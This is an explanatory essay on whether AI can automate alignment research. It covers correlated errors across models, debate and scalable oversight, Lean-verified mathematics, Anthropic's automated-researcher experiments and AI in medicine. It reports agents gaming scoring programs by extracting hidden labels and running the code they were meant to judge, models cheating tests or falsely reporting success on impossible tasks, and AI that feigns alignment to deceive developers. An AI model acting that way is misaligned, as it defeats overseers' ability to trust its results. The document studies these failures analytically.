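1. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of. This removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
2. AI makes mistakes that people would not. An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is a test.
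3. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training sets), data and training methods, so their mistakes are likely to coincide.
4. AI can produce far more research than people can. Reviewers have to hurry, and a safety assessment may rest on a huge body of evidence with hidden connections.
5. A method for aligning superintelligence may depend on concepts that people cannot follow, in which case they could not find an error in it at all.

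These are arguments rather than measurements, and some are better supported than others. Training for approval and shared weights are facts about current AI, while the claim that AI will produce solutions nobody can follow is a prediction. Strange mistakes might become easier to catch once reviewers learn to expect them. Reviewers could also use other AIs to look for errors, but that helps less if those AIs make the same errors.

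### When models agree on the wrong answer

There is good evidence that they often do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters have errors of similar size that correlate at *r*, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging

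*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Ten models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, and ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6.

Better models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the overlap is greatest among accurate models and models from the same developer.

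An obvious remedy is to have a model from another family do the checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 openly available models. If two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

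If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, about 2.2% will, more than four times as many.

Gorbett and colleagues found that correlation between models from different families when they used one method of reading the models' internal activity. Within a family, it was 0.36. But pairing models from different families reduced shared mistakes only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%, and with another method it increased them slightly. Each model's accuracy also mattered, and a more independent checker may also be worse. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

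All these experiments used questions with known answers. They support the claim that AIs share mistakes, but they do not measure how often AIs would share mistakes about alignment.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Shared mistakes matter most when somebody combines many results into a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that the next system is not scheming and all assume the same theory of how AI behaves. Invented probabilities can illustrate how misleading these papers could be together, even if each is reasonable on its own.

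Suppose that a new system is initially as likely to be misaligned as aligned, and that an aligned system passes every study. If a study's main assumption is correct, a misaligned system passes it half the time. If the assumption is false, a misaligned system always passes. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, so a misaligned system passes any one study with probability

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%.

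If the ten studies rest on ten unrelated assumptions, a misaligned system passes all of them with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. If they share one assumption, the probability is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10%.

When a misaligned system has probability *p* of passing everything, the chance that a system which has passed is misaligned is *p*/(1 + *p*). This gives:

| Studies passed | Chance of misalignment, separate assumptions | Chance of misalignment, one shared assumption |
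|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

Someone who wrongly treated the ten studies as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 36. Reviewing the papers one by one would not reveal the mistake, because each paper is equally reliable whether or not the studies are independent. Investigating the assumption would help much more than adding ninety studies of the same kind, which would hardly reduce the danger. Cutting the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would reduce the danger after ten studies to about 1.1%.

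Real assessors would not know everything their evidence has in common. The studies may share methods, the agents may share training, and the human reviewers may share biases. These connections can also change suddenly. For example, the conclusions of many papers might depend on a model being unable to manipulate its own training, and they would all fail together once a model learned how. Assessors could keep the connections simple by relying on a few key papers, but if an AI chose those papers, the assessors would have to trust its choice.

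### No safe trial and error

Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later work exposes it. Companies withdrew thalidomide after it had injured thousands of babies, and governments then tightened the rules for new drugs. Doctors were still there to apply the lesson. If a mistaken safety assessment leads to the release of a dangerous AI system, people may not survive to correct the mistake. Even if the system causes no immediate disaster, it then helps assess its successor.

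Charlie Griffin, who works on alignment at the AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Testing a drug on a patient gives direct feedback but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading. Capabilities researchers can get feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct, since a good idea eventually improves a system's scores or its owner's profits. Griffin suspects that alignment researchers may have no comparable feedback. If so, AI could speed up the capabilities research that creates the danger more than it speeds up alignment research, even if alignment can be solved.

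In an essay published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky writes that people must succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He has long regarded this as the central problem. He does not think alignment is impossible, and expects that people would work it out within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts.

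One reply is that most attempts are not critical, so developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, as OpenAI did when it improved its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. A reader of Griffin's note added that AI progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with small gaps between models. If each model resembles the last, lessons from one should mostly apply to the next. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems provide plenty of information, but doubts that it covers the problems that matter most.

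### A problem that grows with the AI

Those doubts rest on another difference between alignment and disease. Tuberculosis can evolve resistance to drugs, but it does not become harder to cure because the researchers studying it become cleverer. A more capable AI is harder to align than a less capable one, because it has more ways to cause harm and its work is harder to check.

New kinds of problem may also appear as AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, which it can do only above a certain level of ability. If this problem appears about as early as a typical one, as he guesses, then about half the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear even later. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, makes the related point that the misaligned characters models have adopted so far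 are the easy version of the problem, because people can readily verify that they are misaligned.

Clymer replies that the AIs doing the research improve too, so if the steps between generations are small, the task need not become much harder relative to their abilities. That is plausible if the work is much the same at every level of capability. One of his readers thought that different levels bring different kinds of problems, and doubted that stopping a model from making things up helps much in stopping it from flattering people.

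The alignment problem also grows only while somebody keeps building more capable systems. People who wanted AI only to cure disease could try to align a system just capable enough to do that and then stop. Their alignment problem would then be as fixed as the disease, unless competitors built more capable systems.

### Learning from easier tasks

If human approval is unreliable on hard-to-supervise tasks, developers can't simply train AI to win it. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One is to train AI on easier tasks and rely on what it learns to generalise, or carry over, to the harder ones. For example, developers might want an AI that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can score those predictions, and hope that it learns what makes models honest.

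However, the AI may only learn to predict the tests, and the tests may be poor measures of honesty. To find out whether the training had worked, developers would have to judge the AI's experimental designs, which is the task they found too difficult. They don't yet have a theory that predicts how training generalises reliably enough to avoid this.

Irving, a co-author of the paper, gave an example of bad generalisation in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. In about 2022, his team at DeepMind had trained a model to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also taught it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems. Irving remembers disagreeing with Amodei about generalisation as early as 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected good behaviour in training to carry over as models grew. Irving expects a sudden shift somewhere above human level, where nobody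 has any data.

Clymer is more hopeful. He points out that models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages and in programming. This is encouraging, but people could check the models' work in those cases. The same limit applies to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports progress on ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The paper warns that its results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research.

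### Helping people to judge

The other alternative is scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Most of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides and a judge decides who won. The judge may not understand a whole safety assessment but may be able to settle the one point the disagreement depends on.

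In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%, but they were still wrong about four times in ten. When weaker AI models acted as judges, the effects ranged from significant gains to losses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier work that compared oversight methods in four games. For a given gap in ability, debate did best, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

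Irving, who helped invent debate, described an unsolved problem with it in the interview. In experiments led by Beth Barnes at OpenAI, people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater might be sure there was a flaw but be unable to point it out when challenged. Irving thinks any form of scalable oversight could run into this problem once AI is beyond human supervision. Researchers have little chance to study it with current models, whose debates break down after a few turns.

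Safety assessments are also harder to settle by debate than deductive arguments are. A debate can check a deductive argument one step at a time, because the whole argument is valid if every step is. A safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, as in the ten studies, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles this satisfactorily. They suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so that people have fewer results to check and combine.

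Despite these concerns, Irving and his co-author Jacob Pfau have not given up on automation. They helped to found Resolution, a non-profit organisation that plans to raise at least $100 million and spend much of it on automated alignment research. The founders argue that if AI can match people at all intellectual work, by definition it can do alignment research, "though not necessarily before the AIs become misaligned". Their hopes rest partly on mathematics, where AI has advanced quickly and people can check its proofs. But the proofs will describe simplified models of AI, so someone will still have to judge how well those models fit real systems.

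## Evidence on whether AI's answers can be checked, and in time

Leike's idea of asking an AI for many answers and keeping the good ones has now had a large trial in mathematics. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on October 6, 2026, published 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts completely solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%.

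Weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

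Alignment research has produced nothing comparable. Part of the reason may be that mathematicians can check an AI's answers so cheaply.

### What makes a proof cheap to check

About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean code compiles only if every step of the proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote it or whether they were honest.

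One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It proves that the function has no zeros in a wide strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper is 199 pages long, but the statement of the theorem in Lean takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. A mathematician who knows Lean can read those nine lines and have a computer check the proof. People could safely accept such a proof even from a much cleverer AI that wished them harm.

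When checking takes little effort, a low success rate is also harmless. The reviewers in the earlier example rejected 95% of the unsound proposals, but most of the proposals they accepted were still unsound because there were so many unsound ones to begin with. A checker that never accepts a bad proof leaves only sound ones, even if there are few.

Only 21% of OpenAI's results are counterexamples, which anybody can verify by checking a single object. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI is therefore also producing long, general proofs, which took a lot of work to check before languages like Lean existed.

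People have to check the manuscripts that don't include Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of these the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. The withdrawals are a small example of several results failing together because they share one mistake, though in this case the only consequence was brief embarrassment.

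### What the computer leaves to people

A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A natural two-line way of writing this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, even though it cannot be proved.

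So somebody has to compare the Lean statement with the theorem in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise and had published whatever code it had.

An expert can usually, but not always, make the comparison quickly. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. A reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what the Lean version states. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who had done so carefully, and considered the proof itself by far the best evidence that the definitions were right. Wrong definitions would probably have made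 the theorem false, and Axiom's system could not then have proved it.

Alignment lacks an equivalent of the nine lines. If people could define what it means for a superintelligence to follow human intent as precisely as they can define the zeta function, they could ask an AI for a proof without having to trust the AI. But they have no checker for the definition itself. A poor definition could fail as the two-line version of Fermat did, except that the resulting statement might be true and easy to prove.

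### An alignment problem with a score

Progress on some alignment problems can be measured numerically. Anthropic chose one of these problems for its first experiment with automated researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only available supervisor is a weaker one. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves.

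The weak supervisor was a model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the strong student had four billion. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The supervisor labelled the examples, with many mistakes, and the student had to learn from those labels. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could also train a copy of the student on correct labels and see how good it could have been. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

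PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student trained on the supervisor's labels has a PGR of 0 if it reaches 60% and 1 if it reaches 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23, which would mean 64.6% correct in this example. They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work, each in an isolated environment. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They did not have the correct labels, but they could send their predictions to a separate program and get a score back. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97, or 79.4% in the example. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

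The comparison favored the agents, because the people were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit as often as they liked. Still, the agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers also found that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for ideas of this kind. Wen and colleagues expect later ideas to be harder to check if developers reward agents only for results.

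The agents worked better when the researchers gave each a different broad direction to explore. Without this direction, they soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. Nine copies of one model thus produced less variety than one would expect from nine researchers, which is another form of the concern about shared weights.

The agents also cheated. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the weak supervisor. On a programming task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also extracted hidden labels from the scoring program by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose, starting with the answers they were least sure of. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped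 only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours.

### Whether the gains carried over

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on other tasks, because an agent can tune a method to the test without solving the underlying problem. The best idea also worked on mathematics and programming. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for programming.

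The researchers then took one of the top ideas, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger commercial model. It improved results by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did not try hard enough to adapt the idea, and one failed transfer is weak evidence. But someone who hears only the figure of 0.97 will overestimate how far automated alignment research has come.

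Even if a method carried over everywhere it was tried, it would have been shown to work only on tasks with a known answer. The PGR can't be calculated without correct labels, and nobody will have those for a superintelligence's alignment. Success on the scored part of alignment research therefore does not establish success on the rest. The problem the agents worked on may still matter more than most scored problems, because a general way to get good work from a poorly supervised model would also help with the unscored tasks. People would still have to decide whether a method that works for chatbot answers can be trusted with a safety assessment.

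### An older model trains a newer one

Anthropic's follow-up studied ten measurable failures, such as flattery and deception, and its gains carried over better. The agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small open models and tried to improve scores on several tests at once for each failure. Optimising for a single test had not produced methods that generalised. For all ten failures, the winning method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

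Experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. This comparison also favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The training that produced these improvements also seems to have made the models worse at following precise instructions. Their scores fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 percentage points. Each drop on its own was within the margin of error, but if the ten results were independent and each equally likely to be a rise or a fall, all ten would be falls only about once in a thousand times.

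The most relevant experiment for plans in which each generation of AI aligns the next used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early Opus model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

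This is an impressive result for one weekend's work by a weaker model. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the kind of automated audit that Sonnet was optimizing for. The audit covered ten known types of failure. An agent has no score to improve for a failure that nobody has thought of or that first appears in a more capable model. Anthropic lists this as one way such training could go wrong.

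### When the task cannot be done

An alignment researcher may spend months on a problem that turns out to have no solution, or none within reach. It is then useful to say so. Developers have tested models in a simple version of this situation by giving them programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. They published the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29% of samples that it had completed the task.

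The two rates measure different things, so they do not show that one model is more honest than the other. They also do not describe ordinary work. In Anthropic's follow-up, where the tasks were feasible and a monitor read the code before each run, investigators confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had only rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder, which is worrying because the alignment problems that people most want to hand over are the hard ones.

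People know in advance that any report of success on an impossible programming task is false, but they would not know this about an alignment problem. Models are also becoming harder to monitor.

AI may still improve at such work. Leech and colleagues recall that only five years earlier, every AI system struggled with simple arithmetic word problems. AI has since become far better at mathematics. But developers can automatically reward a model for a correct answer in mathematics, and they have no such reward for good judgement about alignment. Bowkis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that despite considerable effort, researchers had made minimal progress on training AI for hard-to-supervise tasks. The progress in mathematics is a good reason not to rule out a breakthrough on these tasks, but a much weaker reason to expect one soon.

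### Safe because weak

People already have to judge the overall safety of real systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because Anthropic had not found it in earlier models, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

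METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing.

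If METR is right, the reassurance is temporary, because a model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, and nobody expects a weak model to cure most diseases. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its argument. For now, though, the finding is rather encouraging for automated alignment research, since today's models can already do some useful alignment work and probably can't take over, which would put them in Carlsmith's sweet spot.

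Researchers could better judge later models if they could see directly what a model was trying to do. Anthropic's interpretability team had hoped eventually to give a complete account of how a neural network works. In December 2026 it changed its priorities because such an account has proved difficult, as Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team will concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months, or by about June 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher three months before then.

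Researchers can increasingly translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on this. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Alongside other safeguards, they may still help catch a model that falsely reports success. A full explanation of that activity would be closer to what Lean offers mathematicians, but the team no longer plans on having one soon.

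### How fast capabilities research is going

How long models stay in the useful range depends partly on how much AI speeds up the research that improves them. To find out, METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of about 1.2 without AI's help.

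The figure warrants caution. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. He still considers the acceleration significant, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

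Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, a doubling that AI plausibly caused. Anthropic had said only that it might cross the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Compounding is a large assumption, because a single doubling shows that AI can speed up its own development but not that each speed-up will produce another.

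In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

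Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed in a few weeks or Kavukcuoglu meant something the index does not measure, such as how quickly the company releases models. The index deserves more weight than the interview, since a steady trend in a company's own data is harder to explain away than a general remark. AI may still be speeding up one company much more than another.

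Even the middle estimate would matter for alignment. In the earlier example, alignment needed ten years of work at the old pace and dangerous AI was six years away. If capabilities research runs twice as fast from now on, the six years become three, and alignment research must go more than three times as fast to be ready. Nobody can tell whether it is going that fast. METR and Google DeepMind could measure the pace of capabilities research because capabilities can be scored, but a similar index for alignment would have to omit the parts that people do not know how to measure.

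### Which research is easier to automate

The experiments at Anthropic suggest that AI can automate the scored parts of alignment research about as readily as it automates other scored work. The agents improved their scores, found shortcuts and occasionally produced something that people had missed, much as one would expect in capabilities research. The two fields probably differ in how much of their work has a score.

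Griffin's worry about feedback applies even to alignment failures that can be scored. Anthropic's agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, and each attempt to fix one would then take far longer. Anthropic warns that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

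A rough calculation shows how much the scored share could matter. Suppose that AI does the scored part of a field's work *k* times faster, while people do the rest at the old pace. If *c* is the share of the work that has a score, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*k*).

With invented shares, this gives:

| Share of work with a score | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
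|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |

If 80% of capabilities research can be scored but only 50% of alignment research can, and AI does the scorable work ten times faster, capabilities research speeds up about twice as much. The gap grows as AI improves, because the work left to humans takes up more and more of the time spent on alignment research. Anyone who expects alignment to catch up simply because AI becomes more capable is assuming that the scorable shares are similar, or that AI can also take over the work that can't be scored.

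The real shares are unknown, and capabilities research has a human part too. Google DeepMind's figure of 88% suggests this part may be large. The formula also does not account for Carlsmith's argument that alignment experiments may need less computing power.

The formula does suggest where extra effort would help most. Suppose half of alignment research has a score and AI already does that half ten times faster than people. Raising that to a hundred times would increase the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0. Halving the time people need for the unscored half would instead increase it to 3.3, provided they judged the work as well as before.

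## Disease and climate: how far intelligence is what is missing

Work that AI cannot speed up limits progress in medicine and climate policy, just as it does in alignment research. Anyone who expects AI to cure disease or stop climate change is therefore assuming that much of the delay comes from a lack of intelligence.

### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Economists talk about the marginal return to labour or machinery, meaning what a little more of it adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In his 2024 essay, Amodei applies the idea to intelligence. He asks how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon, and he lists five things that may limit the answer:

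1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that even an enormously powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can.
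4. Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments can hold back technology that works, such as nuclear power.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

Amodei rejects both the view that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the view that a slow world would make it nearly useless. He treats physical laws as the only absolute limits, and expects the others to hold AI back a great deal at first but less later, as it finds ways around them. For example, AI might develop tests on cells that replace experiments on live animals.

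He says the list is a guess, and he offers no way to measure how strongly each limit applies. It still helps explain how one AI could excel at one problem and barely help with another. Alignment researchers are better off than biologists on the first limit, since many of their experiments run at computer speed. They may be worse off on the second, because nobody can yet observe a superintelligence. More intelligence might therefore help them as little as it would help the particle physicists.

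### From a discovery to a patient

Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biological discovery. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical about fitting 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others.

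The evidence from history is suggestive but subject to hindsight bias. Because we know CRISPR worked, it looks like an idea somebody should have had earlier. Biologists in the 1990s had many other promising ideas, and they could learn only through experiments which were worth pursuing.

A promising drug then has to go through clinical trials. Phase 1 mainly tests its safety in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs that it works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. Suppose discovery takes 4 years and trials take 6 (these figures are invented). If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 0.4 + 6 = 6.4 years. Making discovery instantaneous would save less than five more months.

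Amodei expects trials to become faster too, because he thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support him. Let *d* be a drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly

16/*d*²

patients in each group. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a drug five times as effective needs only 16. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks that about a year could be enough for a drug that works very well. In the example, the total would then be 1.4 years.

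However, sixteen patients would reveal almost nothing about rare side effects, and trials for slow diseases take a long time even when the treatment has a strong effect. This delay is worst for ageing treatments, whose benefits may take decades to appear. The rejuvenation medicine in Bostrom's calculation would therefore be among the hardest treatments to test. Amodei admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within a decade without yet knowing it.

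His solution is to find biological markers that reliably show how fast a person is ageing, and to build better animal and cell models, or even simulations, that predict what a drug will do in people. This would save a lot of time, but trials on patients also allow doctors to use a drug designed by an AI they don't trust. If doctors replaced those trials with a simulation, they would be relying on a proxy, as alignment researchers already do. Part of the contrast between medicine and alignment therefore depends on keeping patient trials, even though they slow medicine down.

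An approved drug also has to reach patients. Amodei points out that people generally do use new drugs once they exist, which is not true of every useful technology. He thinks that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. AI could help by planning vaccination campaigns, or by inventing treatments that are easier to deliver, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once. It has less power over corruption, or over people who refuse treatment. Adding eight years for distribution to the invented example gives:

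| Scenario | Discovery | Trials | Distribution | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Trials also cut to one year | 0.4 | 1 | 8 | 9.4 |
| Distribution also twice as fast | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 5.4 |

These times are for a single drug. If AI discovers ten times as many good drugs and companies test them all at once, patients still wait years for the first one, but then ten times as many arrive. AI could therefore transform medicine without making any one treatment arrive quickly, provided that companies can find enough money, doctors and volunteers for the extra trials.

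### What AI has achieved in medicine so far

More intelligence has helped medicine most clearly in diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, weigh the cost of those tests, and debate before settling on a diagnosis. The South Korean reporter 박 (2026) gives the main results in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

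The doctors in the comparison were general practitioners and general internists. Hospitals would normally give such hard cases to specialists or to a team, so the study does not show that AI beats the best care available. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

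Researchers from that hospital and Harvard had already tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients, grading its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission to a ward. The model matched and often outperformed the doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

These results will probably improve. The journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the gain in Microsoft's study came from better underlying models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. OpenAI has released stronger models since. Diagnosis suits AI because the necessary information is often in the patient's records or one test away, but a correct diagnosis doesn't help much if there is no treatment.

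New treatments are arriving more slowly. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, cites an analysis from a 2026 cancer conference that found 117 drugs developed with the help of AI had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2. The others have not necessarily failed, since many may not have had time to finish.

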